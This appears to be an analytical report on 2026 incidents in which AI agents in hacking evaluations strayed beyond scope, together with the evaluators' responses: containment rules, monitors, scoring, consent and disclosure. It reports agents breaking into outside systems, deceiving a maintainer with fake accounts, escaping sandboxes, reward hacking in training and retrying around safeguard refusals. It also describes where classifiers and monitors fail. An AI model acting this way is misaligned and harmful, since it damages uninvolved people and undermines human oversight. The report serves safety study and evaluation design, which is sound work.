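Mythos 5 was harder to stop. It stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder of the scope was the last thing it read, but in only 40% when three more turns of its own work followed the reminder. The experiment didn't test rules given at the start of a task. Such a rule might lose its effect in the same way over a run of many hours. It might also work better than a late reminder, because the model in the replays was already close to taking harmful action, and an early rule could keep it from getting there.

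An agent that knows the scope of its task may still go beyond it. Each task given to OpenAI's agents specified which flaw to use, and METR found that agents joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they recognised that it was outside their task.

### What the models had learned

Training most plausibly explains why some models went so much further than others. OpenAI found that its research model had earned rewards during training for cheating and for using parts of the system that it wasn't supposed to touch. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task as its designers intended. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a hidden program. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received full credit. Such probing became more common over at least one of the model's training runs.

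Anthropic's most important decision was probably to release a version of Mythos 5 trained without tasks designed to teach it limits. One such task was a deliberately impossible job in which the model was rewarded only for accepting failure. Anthropic had also trained a version with these tasks, but it had some weak evidence that they made the model lazier, and its employees found the version without them much more usable. Safety tests showed only a small difference between the two. Anthropic now calls its choice a mistake.

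A later experiment supports that judgement. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from the middle of its training and gave it a wider range of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, this copy averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1. But Anthropic found no single root cause, and biased reasoning hadn't become more common during Mythos 5's training. The missing tasks may therefore explain why nothing corrected the behaviour, more than how it began.

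Mythos 5's readiness to call everything a simulation may also come partly from training. Many training tasks use imitation websites, and Anthropic thinks its models may tend to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest actions, such as guessing passwords or bypassing logins, by saying, correctly, that the website wasn't real. These episodes were concentrated in a group of computer tasks, some of which could not be solved in the intended way.

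### Replaying the incidents in a simulation

To compare more models, Anthropic built a simulated capture-the-flag exercise that models could solve only by going outside the stated scope. It counted how often each model took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious code, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Another set of simulated tasks, unrelated to hacking, measured how often models tried to leave their sandbox.

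| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 (about 30% against about 80%), as Anthropic emphasises, but on the hacking exercise both did somewhat worse than Opus 4.6 and 4.7. This suggests that Mythos 5 was an outlier, rather than that each generation behaves better than the last. The sandbox results look more like steady progress. Anthropic also describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, although Anthropic's figure for Sonnet 4.6 is higher.

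Recognising that the exercise was fake did not stop the models from taking harmful actions. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had said that at least part of the situation wasn't real. Mythos 5 said this of the whole environment in 76% of such runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the systems were real but decided that the people were bots or actors. These statements were correct, unlike those in the original incident. A model that does damage in what it correctly believes is a simulation might hold back on the real internet, in which case the test's rates of harmful action are too high.

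The rates may also be too high because an AI auditor ran the exercise and actively tried to bring out bad behaviour. A fixed test would probably produce lower rates. Nobody knows how often an agent in ordinary work meets an impossible task with unclear limits, so the 82% can't be turned into a rate for everyday use.

Anthropic also built a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face, and none of the eight models in the table carried it out. A version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs. This supports the idea that reward hacking in training contributed to OpenAI's incident. But the test is weak evidence that the eight models are safe, because the simulation left out much of what happened in July, when hundreds of agents worked together for days.

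Anthropic attributes the newer models' better results to changes in training, though this is not the only possible explanation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI also found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model it had tested, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models have improved or are just more aware of being tested. That awareness could skew results either way. A model that thinks it is playing a harmless hacking game may do more damage than it would in reality, while one that suspects the testers are looking for misconduct may do less.

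## How can a test be contained without spoiling its result?

An evaluator can protect outsiders by cutting an agent off from them, but this may also remove things a real attacker would have. After agents in hacking exercises acted against real organisations in the summer of 2026, evaluators had to decide how much realism to give up. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, sets out the stricter rules under which the tests restarted. The company follows these rules and has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to do the same. AISI had announced its own changes on 4 August, and OpenAI described its plan on 26 August in a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face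 incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| | Anthropic's rules for partners | AISI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | None by default, with exceptions case by case | Staff must justify it | None for high-risk work, apart from a cached service; live fetching for other work case by case |
| Isolation | Partners verify it before every evaluation | Fine-grained controls on what agents can reach | Virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls |
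| Tasks | Partners confirm that a solution exists | Extra checks that the intended route works | Training that rewards a model for recognising a broken task |
| Scope | Every prompt states targets, permitted actions and network limits | Designers limit in advance how far an agent could stray | Training to stay within the original task |
| Monitoring | Live, and ends a run that leaves its scope | Live, and able to flag or block actions | Required when its stronger models use tools in tests, with alerts to staff |

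### Cutting off the internet

Anthropic admits that it relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. When that configuration was wrong, nothing else kept the agents in. Under the new rules, the sandbox may have only one outside connection, to the model itself. Before the evaluation, partners also have the model search the sandbox for weaknesses, under close human supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it gets out.

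Anthropic recommends testing the sandbox at length, because an evaluation may consist of thousands of runs. Suppose the sandbox has a flaw that an agent would find in one run out of 1,000. Fifty trial runs would have about a 5% chance of revealing it, but an evaluation of 2,000 runs would have about an 86% chance of at least one agent finding it. A short check that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a long evaluation will be safe.

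Isolation affects the result mainly by taking away tools, as when the librarian's agent couldn't fetch a newer package. An evaluator can put the package in the sandbox beforehand, but only if someone guesses that the agent will need it.

AISI allowed outside access partly to match what a capable attacker would have. This implies that a sealed test can miss some abilities, but AISI doesn't estimate how much it would miss. That probably depends on the task. An agent that has to turn a specified flaw into a working attack should need less outside access than one that has to get through an unfamiliar company network.

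An open connection can also make a score too high. Most of the cheating OpenAI sees involves simple shortcuts, such as finding the answers on public websites. If a test's answers are online, sealing the sandbox should make the result more accurate.

Both OpenAI and AISI are trying to keep some of the benefits of internet access. OpenAI lets high-risk workloads use a cached internet service for specific purposes but bars them from reaching the internet directly or through another system. AISI is building network controls into its cyber ranges that should preserve some realism, and it already used such controls in all its other evaluations. These measures might let an agent read a manual but not send messages to strangers. The agent would still lack access to anything the evaluators had not stored or allowed.

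### Anthropic's October suspension

In October, Anthropic went further than its August rules. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude. The model exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around the limits of a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

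Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026), although it considers the impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the summer's break-ins. The suspension will last until the company can guarantee control of its agents, according to *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (Europa Press, 2026).

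The August rules concern hacking tests, which often don't need the internet because the evaluator builds the target and puts it in the sandbox. Testing whether an agent can find an obscure fact or book a table is much harder offline, because the evaluator has to save copies of web pages or build imitation sites. Saved pages are the same for every model, so a score can't change because a site did. But they include only what someone thought to save, and an imitation site may lack the broken links and confusing forms that make the real one difficult. These effects are inferences from how such tests work, and their size is unknown.

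A test on imitation sites also can't show how an agent behaves when it knows it is on the real internet. An agent that submits a false form to an imitation police site may be reckless, or it may have worked out that the site is fake. This ambiguity matters more in tests of what an agent tends to do than in tests of what it can do.

Deliberate internet access is also no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

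### Telling the agent what it may do

The prompts in Anthropic's incidents wrongly said that there was no internet access. Anthropic now wants limits phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims such as "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies even if a sandbox failure makes the claim false. AISI says it left out explicit limits because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed them.

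The set-up around a model can greatly change its behaviour. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model working on ExploitGym attacks systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, running the model in a public product's scaffold, with that product's standing instructions, could cut the rate to less than a hundredth of what it was with the simpler prompts that OpenAI uses for research models. The scaffold and the instructions changed together, so the result doesn't show how much the wording contributed.

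OpenAI measured how often the model strayed, but not how well it did the task. Stating the scope might also raise or lower the capability score, though this is an inference. The model might score lower if caution kept it from taking an aggressive step that the rules allow, or higher because it no longer spends hours on systems that can't help it. A list of targets could also make the exercise too easy, because a real attacker would have to find out which machines mattered.

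*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared decisions by six models that OpenAI studied in safety evaluations with their decisions in similar real use. All six had lower success rates in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose changed the success rate substantially. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose had opposite effects.

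Hsu and Arnesen studied how agents respond to warnings and restrictions, not the most they can do, so applying their findings to hacking tests is a guess. If the findings do apply, evaluators should worry less about revealing that an exercise is a test than about what their rules imply about its purpose. A long list of forbidden actions might lead the agent to think evaluators are grading its restraint, when they want to measure its skill.

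### Checking that the task has a solution

Agents often look for other ways to finish when a task is impossible, so Anthropic asks partners to confirm that every challenge is solvable in principle. This check should mostly improve the measurement. If the 198 of 898 ExploitGym tasks that none of OpenAI's models had solved were impossible, a perfect agent would score 78%, and a reader might mistake the missing 22% for a limit of the model.

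Requiring proof that a task can be solved has a drawback, because the most convincing proof is that someone has already solved it. If evaluators kept only tasks with known solutions, they might lose the ones best able to reveal an unusually capable agent. AISI's Zero Energy network, which has no deliberately planted weak route, would be hard to certify in advance. A check can also go out of date during a run, as happened when the Anthropic research model's target shut down after 24 hours.

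OpenAI is also addressing the problem through training, by making wider use of graders that reward models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. A model that has learned to stop might also give up on a hard task it could have completed. This is also an inference, though Anthropic had weak evidence that training of this kind made a model lazier. An evaluator measuring maximum ability would have to determine whether a model stopped early because the task was broken or because it gave up too soon.

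### Ending a run

Anthropic found that Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked its three main incidents. But the classifiers are poor monitors for hacking tests, because they would also block the tests themselves. A monitor has to allow an attack on the practice target and stop the same attack on anyone else. Anthropic therefore requires partners to give the monitor the scope of the exercise. The monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network activity. If the agent leaves the scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

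In its own tests, Anthropic uses a classifier that blocks the action before it takes effect. OpenAI leaves more of the decision to people. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. In a slow case, an agent could therefore keep working for about an hour after the activity is detected. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

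OpenAI concludes that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Anthropic finds that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its incidents. But both companies already knew what had happened in these cases, and a monitor may do worse on behaviour that nobody has studied.

Anthropic's rules specify when to end a run but not how to score it. Suppose an evaluator gives an agent 100 runs, of which 30 succeed, 60 fail and the monitor stops 10. There are three simple ways to treat the stopped runs:

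| Treatment of the 10 stopped runs | Success rate | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 30 of 100, or 30% | None would have succeeded |
| Leave them out | 30 of 90, or 33% | They would have succeeded as often as the rest |
| Count them as successes | 40 of 100, or 40% | All would have succeeded |

If the evaluator assumes nothing about the stopped runs, the success rate for these 100 runs is between 30% and 40%. The width of this range equals the share of runs that the monitor stopped. The agent's underlying rate is less certain because 100 runs are only a sample. The usual 95% interval is about 22% to 40% for the lower figure and about 31% to 50% for the higher one, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 50%.

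Leaving out the stopped runs can bias the success rate, because a monitor doesn't stop runs at random. If agents mostly leave the scope when they are stuck, most of the ten stopped runs would probably have failed by the permitted route, and an evaluator who counts only that route would put the rate close to 30%. An evaluator who wants to know what an attacker could achieve by any means might lean towards 40%, because an attacker wouldn't stop an agent for leaving the scope. The two could agree about what happened in the ten runs and still report different rates, because they count different things as success.

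A range of 30% to 40% can be too wide for a decision. If a developer's warning level is 35%, the result doesn't show whether the agent has reached it. If a second agent succeeds 35 times with no stopped runs, nobody can tell which agent did better. A cautious developer could use the 40% figure, much as OpenAI counted Astra's refusals as correct answers. A company that wants to buy a reliable agent would care more about the 30% figure.

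An infrastructure fault stopped one of GPT-6 Astra's 12 runs on Zero Energy. Leaving that run out is much easier to defend than leaving out runs that a monitor ended, because the fault was unrelated to the agent's behaviour. Even if the run counts as a failure, the success rate is still 92%.

False alarms could especially distort the results of long tasks. Suppose a monitor wrongly stops the agent at one action in every 1,000, with each alarm independent of the others. The monitor would cut short about 10% of runs with 100 actions, but about 85% of runs with 1,900, roughly the number Mythos 5 took in its PyPI incident. The agent might then seem unable to do long tasks only because the monitor had more chances to interrupt it.

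Halting a whole evaluation can also distort its result. OpenAI is developing tools that can stop evaluations by workload, agent or task type, but these would also end runs in which the agent had done nothing wrong. If AISI had halted its Zero Energy test after 20 hours, it would have cut off at least half of GPT-6 Astra's runs and no more than half of the faster GPT-6.2 Astra's. GPT-6 Astra could then have looked much less capable, even though it mainly needed more time.

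### The dispute over realism

AISI still says that cyber evaluations need to be realistic. But it also says that it had judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. It now requires staff to justify access.

The argument for giving an agent access during a test is that restricting it can produce a misleadingly low score. A developer may rely on that score and release the model with weak safeguards, which could leave outsiders less safe for much longer than the restrictions protected them.

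This argument is weaker when the agent does well in the sealed test. If the agent didn't cheat, a high score already shows that it has the ability, and an internet connection is unlikely to change that conclusion. A low or borderline score leaves more doubt, but a developer can still keep the test sealed and tighten its controls, as OpenAI did after its inconclusive result for Astra in August.

The published rules also use different criteria for exceptions. AISI asks for a reason to grant access. For tests of its unreleased models, Anthropic works with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its declared scope. An evaluation might have a good reason to need the internet and still fail Anthropic's condition because nobody can monitor it well enough. This arrangement also gives Anthropic a say in how realistic an outside test of its own model can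 be.

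## What do evaluators owe the people a test might harm?

When an evaluator and a developer agree to give an agent internet access, the people it might reach have no say in the decision. The maintainer who turned down Mythos 5's malicious code in July 2026 hadn't volunteered for the test and was arguing with invented people. AISI was running the test to help protect the public, which includes that maintainer.

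A model can also impose on strangers without hacking anything. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, saying it might have seen someone who matched a description. According to 102.5 The Bone's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), an ABC News report, Anthropic had told the model to make up and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and buying things, but not submitting forms. The site flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached homicide investigators, who might otherwise have looked for a witness who didn't exist.

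### Consent, harm and fairness

Researchers who study computer networks faced this problem long before AI agents did. *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012), the main statement of ethics for their field, sets out four principles:

- Respect for persons: people take part voluntarily and know what they are agreeing to. Researchers also respect people whom the work affects but doesn't study.
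- Beneficence: researchers avoid doing harm, and assess the probable harms and benefits systematically.
- Justice: researchers distribute the burdens and benefits fairly, and don't choose arbitrarily who bears the risk.
- Respect for law and public interest: researchers find out which laws apply, are open about their methods and results, and answer for their actions.

Respect for law is the new one. The others come from the Belmont Report of 1979, which guides American medical and behavioural research.

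Dittrich and colleagues want researchers to ask whether their work could harm anyone, including people it doesn't study. That standard covers the maintainer and the person whose account Opus 4.7 deleted. A strict reader of the American rules on "human subjects" might conclude that a hacking test has none, because a cyber range contains no people.

Evaluators can't ask everyone on the internet for permission. In research that the US government funds, an ethics board can waive consent only if the study would otherwise be impracticable, the risk is minimal, the waiver doesn't harm people's rights or welfare, and the researchers tell those people afterwards where appropriate. A test that gives a hacking agent an open internet connection and no cyber classifiers would have difficulty meeting the conditions on risk and welfare. These rules don't necessarily bind a company's own tests or those of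 a British institute, but they suggest a sensible default, which is that evaluators who can't ask for consent should keep the agent away from people who haven't given it.

AISI's test raises the problem of consent most directly, because AISI opened the connection on purpose. Anthropic thought its hacking tests were sealed, so its mistake was a lack of care.

Keeping an agent away from outsiders reduces the risk but can't remove it. Dittrich and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a researcher runs live malicious software to see how criminals control it. The software might infect other computers despite several layers of protection. They say the review board should compare this risk with the risks computer users already face every day and weigh it against the value of understanding the software, so the risk alone doesn't mean the researcher must stop.

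This comparison gives mixed results for agents. A malicious package that stays on a public registry for an hour is a fairly ordinary hazard, at least for security companies, but a campaign by several invented people to wear down one maintainer is much less ordinary. The value of the test is also easy to overstate. A sealed test would have produced much of the same knowledge, so only the additional knowledge from internet access can justify the additional risk. The calculation counts benefits to society but not to the researcher, which matters when a developer is testing a model it hopes to sell.

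Dittrich and colleagues would judge a researcher by what a reasonable member of the field would do. AISI says open internet access and disabled classifiers were common practice, and some experts accept this. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, calls the experiment "good science and reasonable practice". Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, is more critical, saying, "You just don't test without monitoring." But Hobbhahn also thinks AISI should have had purpose-built monitoring from the start, so the two agree on the main failure. It is hard to justify leaving out monitoring for the sake of realism, since a monitor that stays silent until the agent leaves its scope needn't change the task.

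Fairness has received less attention. No evaluator chose the victims, but an agent looking for an easy way in will tend to find organisations with weak security. Anthropic says its models used basic techniques and found no complex flaws. These organisations may also be among the least likely to notice a break-in, and the first two that Anthropic reached had not noticed theirs. The burden therefore fell partly on people with little protection, while the developers learned how to make their products safer. Evaluators can return some of the benefit by helping with repairs, as Anthropic has done. OpenAI also gave Hugging Face access to its programme for security defenders.

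### How long people waited to hear

Someone whose password an agent has stolen can't change it until they know about the theft. These are the dates for the four best-documented disclosures:

| Case | Activity began | Evaluator recognised it | Affected parties told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face break-in | 11 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | April, for the earliest | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
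| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | Before 4 August | 4 August |
| Anthropic, police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |

OpenAI told Hugging Face about the intrusion on the day it recognised its own models' work, which makes its warning look the quickest, but the warning came late for Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already found the intrusion, begun to contain it and published an account on 16 July. By the time the two companies compared notes, it had replaced two of the stolen credentials that OpenAI had found.

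Measuring notification time from when an evaluator recognises an incident makes evaluators who don't monitor their tests look prompt. By that measure, Anthropic took three days to start notifying the organisations in its first three incidents. Measured from the start of the activity, the delay in telling the victim of the earliest incident was at least 88 days. AISI's monitoring was not designed for the evaluation, but it still caught the problem within three days, which helped the people affected more than a fast press release would have.

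The Philadelphia police made the same point when they called the two-month delay in "detecting and reporting" the tip unacceptable. Anthropic needed 72 of the 81 days to discover what had happened, but the other nine are harder to explain. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police found the tip in the website's records once Anthropic had told them about it, so an early, incomplete warning would have been enough.

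Evaluators can reasonably tell the victims of a test before they tell the public. Before publishing, AISI worked with GitHub to remove what its agents had left there. It had briefed the National Cyber Security Centre on the day it found the problem, according to *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*, a news report by the law firm Pinsent Masons.

Dittrich and colleagues recommend that researchers draw up a contact list before they start. If researchers can't reach every individual, they can tell a service provider that can. GitHub, for example, helped AISI notify the users its agents had dealt with. Such a list is less useful when an agent picks its own targets, and at the end of July Anthropic was still trying to reach the third organisation.

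### Who checks the evaluator's account?

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all asked METR for an independent review, but on different terms. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. The two reviewers received about 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' raw reasoning, and wrote 91 pages.

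That week includes the attack but not the warnings in May, the June alert after which staff let the tests continue, or the company's response once it knew. So the reviewers could say much more about the agents' behavior than about OpenAI's. OpenAI says it is separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents in training and testing. It also used outside security experts, including CrowdStrike, but retained them to assist its lawyers.

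Anthropic's terms are broader. The trade publication SecurityWeek reports that METR has wide-ranging access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. In July, Anthropic also planned to let METR run the models involved. Running them could matter a great deal, because Anthropic revised its own explanation after replaying the incidents, and a reviewer with only the transcripts couldn't have repeated those experiments. Preparing for the review was already useful, since Anthropic found its fourth incident while collecting material for METR. AISI was still settling the scope of its review when it disclosed its incident in August.

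A company has some good reasons to limit access, since transcripts may contain victims' data, working attacks or details of an unreleased model. But if the company chooses the dates and documents, it also chooses which of its own decisions the reviewer can examine. A reviewer could instead see everything in confidence and mark whatever the company removes from the published version. One organisation would still be reviewing all three cases while depending on the developers' cooperation for much of its other work.

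Reviews after the event also come too late for the people in the table. Under the rules that Dittrich and colleagues describe, an ethics board reviews risky research before it starts and at least once a year afterwards, and can halt it after a serious accident. A scheduled review might have helped AISI, which admits that it didn't revisit its judgement on internet access quickly enough, although a year is long compared with the time between generations of models. Dittrich and colleagues also warn that many boards lack computing expertise and may wrongly exempt a risky project, so researchers have to point out the dangers themselves.

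### What to publish

Other evaluators need to know what went wrong to avoid repeating it. Hobbhahn thinks AISI was right to disclose its incident, and both AISI and OpenAI published long technical reports. Anthropic published a transcript of the run in which Mythos 5 uploaded its malicious package, so that others could build on the analysis. In July it withheld the other transcripts to protect the organisations concerned.

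Forlini also criticises OpenAI for leaving out of its report any code, the prompt it gave the agents, and the real messages between agents that its staff had shown at a security conference. Hugging Face, the victim, had published lines of code and evidence from its own systems four weeks earlier.

Some of these omissions are easier to defend than others. Code from an attack may help someone repeat it, and Dittrich and colleagues note that criminals may exploit a newly published flaw faster than the owners of affected systems can repair it. That is a good reason to tell the software's maker first, as OpenAI did. A prompt for a hacking exercise is much less likely to identify a victim or give an attacker something new. It could also be very useful to other evaluators. Anthropic's replays showed that a clear statement of scope can completely stop the behaviour in some models, so evaluators who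 can't see the prompt can't tell how much of the behaviour was due to its wording.

Disclosure can also benefit the company that makes it, which is a reason to want evidence from someone other than the developer. Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators wondered whether the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents were stunts to show off powerful products. It is hard to believe that the Hugging Face break-in was a stunt, because the victim disclosed it without knowing who was responsible.

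### Does the search spread the ability?

Critics of public evaluations see a dilemma in capability elicitation. Evaluators who make little effort miss abilities and give people false reassurance, but those who make a great effort and publish their methods do capability research for everyone, because a prompt or scaffold that gets more out of one model may well work on the next.

Defenders of elicitation reply that the ability exists whether or not anyone measures it. A government that doesn't know about it may leave its networks badly protected, and a developer may release the model with weak safeguards. An attacker may then be the first to discover the ability. This risk is most serious for models whose weights anyone can download.

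Defenders can also argue that evaluators add little to what developers already do. METR's comparison with Claude Code and Codex fits this argument, since its own scaffolds did about as well as the commercial ones and publishing them would have taught the industry little. But the tasks in that comparison were close to the work companies pay for. Companies have less commercial reason to bring out a model's ability to attack a network or handle a pathogen, so an evaluator's methods might be new there.

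Evaluators can partly avoid the dilemma by publishing a score without the technique behind it. Suppose a new prompt raises a model's success rate on dangerous tasks from 10% to 30%. The developer needs the higher figure to choose its safeguards, and a government needs it to judge how serious the risk is. Neither decision requires publishing the prompt, which the evaluator can share privately with the developer and with a second evaluator who can check the result. Other researchers would have to take the 30% on trust, and attackers would learn from it that a better prompt exists. These drawbacks seem smaller than those of publishing the prompt, particularly for a model that nobody can withdraw.

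Tests can leave dangerous material behind. On 19 July, agents based on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the company's systems, and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI later stopped all use of the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack and moved its weights into restricted storage. An evaluator who deliberately brings out a dangerous ability therefore has to secure the model and remove anything it leaves behind, as well as decide what to publish.

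### Permission and legal responsibility

A security tester normally needs the owner's permission to break into a computer. An evaluator can permit an agent to attack the evaluator's own practice network, but not somebody else's. Approval from an ethics board doesn't change this. Dittrich and colleagues warn that privacy and trespass laws may still require the system owner's consent, even after a board has waived it for research. They also tell researchers to respect contracts and acceptable-use policies. GitHub has confirmed that AISI's agents violated its terms of service.

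Criminal liability is less clear, because it often depends on what somebody intended. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. The basic offence in Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires the person to know that the access is unauthorised. The evaluators in these tests say that nobody chose the outside targets or wanted the agents to attack them. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but a court can't convict a model.

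A civil claim for negligence depends on whether someone failed to take reasonable care, and doesn't require intent. This is close to the test that Dittrich and colleagues propose for researchers. A court might have to divide responsibility between the developer of the model, the organisation that ran the test and the supplier that built the environment. Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but that doesn't settle who is liable.

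The Hugging Face break-in has already prompted a lawsuit against OpenAI, according to 102.5 The Bone. Martin is wary of passing new laws after every incident. He told Scientific American that better monitoring and clearer civil liability may deal with the failures in testing. He thinks the larger problem is deciding who is responsible once businesses release agents into general use, where the people affected may not know which company's agent they have dealt with.

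## What does an unrestricted test say about safe use?

In AISI's July tests, Mythos 5 acted outside the exercise in 21% of its runs. The same model underlies Fable 5, which anyone can use, but the 21% does not measure how often Fable 5 would do the same. Anthropic notes that those runs lacked Fable 5's cyber safeguards, and they were all hacking exercises. Finding out how often Fable 5 does harm in an office requires testing it on office work.

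The unrestricted result is still useful to that person, because it gives an idea of how bad things could get if the restrictions failed.

### From a score to a rate of harm

Suppose someone tries to misuse a product in one session out of 10,000. The safeguards miss one such attempt in 100, and the model succeeds in 80% of the attempts that get through. Multiplying the three gives 0.8 harmful sessions per million. These numbers are invented, but they show how much each part matters:

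| Change to the example | Harmful sessions per million |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8 |
| The model succeeds 40% of the time | 0.4 |
| The safeguards miss one attempt in 10 | 8 |
| There are no safeguards | 80 |
| A thief has the weights and uses them only for misuse | 800,000 |

An unrestricted test provides only the 80%. The developer has to get the other two numbers elsewhere, and in this example an error about the safeguards could easily matter more than an error about the model. Even an accurate rate doesn't settle whether to release the product. A product with 100 million sessions a month would have 80 harmful ones, which might be tolerable if the harm is a rude email but not if a hospital loses the use of its computers.

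The simple multiplication also assumes that the safeguards fail equally often no matter how capable the model is, which isn't always true. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox using the same kind of skill the test was measuring. A high hacking score is therefore a reason to expect sandboxes and network controls to fail more often. The score matters less for a restriction such as keeping the library's password off the machine.

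The example covers only deliberate misuse. Redwood Research's distinction between the two kinds of elicitation applies here, because a bound on what an attacker could get out of a model is weak evidence about what the model might do unprompted.

### One model, two products

Anthropic's June release of Fable 5 shows that a capability score alone reveals little about how safely a model can be used. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 automatically passes certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model that can't complete the most dangerous ones.

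Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would get the same hacking score with every safeguard off, so Anthropic needed other reasons to offer them to different users, such as how likely a vetted defender is to misuse the model and how much good the defender could do with it. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

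At launch, Anthropic said Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. This figure is useful to customers who worry about interruptions, but it doesn't measure safety. Two products could both interrupt 4% of sessions while one let through half of the dangerous requests. Testers can measure that share only by sending dangerous requests to the finished product and counting how many it answers.

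Tests also need to include ordinary tasks, because an agent can do harm without an attacker. If an agent completes 300 ordinary jobs without a harmful mistake, its true rate of harmful mistakes could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Supporting a claim of less than one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 such jobs. The jobs must also resemble the real ones, with the same permissions and the same supervision, because a librarian handling an eleventh approval request may read it less carefully than a paid tester would.

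### Would the released safeguards have stopped the incidents?

After the summer's incidents, Anthropic and OpenAI both argued that the safeguards on their released products would have caught the behavior that the tests allowed. Their arguments are some of the most direct evidence linking the unrestricted tests to released products.

Anthropic ran three kinds of safeguard on the records of its three main incidents. The cyber classifiers of Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 block dangerous hacking work, and a single flag can end a session. Auto mode, a feature of Claude Code, checks actions that no rule allows and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, but lets the agent continue. An offline monitor checks the record afterwards, so it can raise an alarm but can't prevent anything.

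| Model in the incident | Cyber classifiers | Auto mode | Offline monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Would have blocked it | Refused 66% of actions | Would probably have missed it |
| Opus 4.7 | Would have blocked it | Refused 55% of actions | Would have flagged it |
| Research model | Would have blocked it | Refused 7% of actions | Would have flagged it, but probably only because the model wrote about the harm |

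The classifiers did best. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, but probably because the instructions described an offensive hacking exercise. If an agent misbehaved while repairing a library program, its instructions would contain no such clue. Anthropic therefore also ran the classifiers on the models' actions without the instructions, and each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in every incident. This second result is much better evidence that the classifiers would stop a similar attack in a product.

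Auto mode's 7% is worse than it may look, because auto mode refuses only the action it catches and the other 93% go ahead. If any flag ended the session instead, a safeguard that caught 7% of actions independently would let a run of 50 actions finish less than 3% of the time. Anthropic suggests that auto mode caught so few because the research model's run looked too much like a normal hacking exercise, which auto mode had instructions to allow. When auto mode refused an action by Mythos 5, the model often tried something similar. Anthropic saw only simple variations and thinks auto mode would broadly have stopped the model, but didn't test enough to say how often it would get through. After three refusals in a row, auto mode asks the user, so the outcome also depends on whether the user is paying attention.

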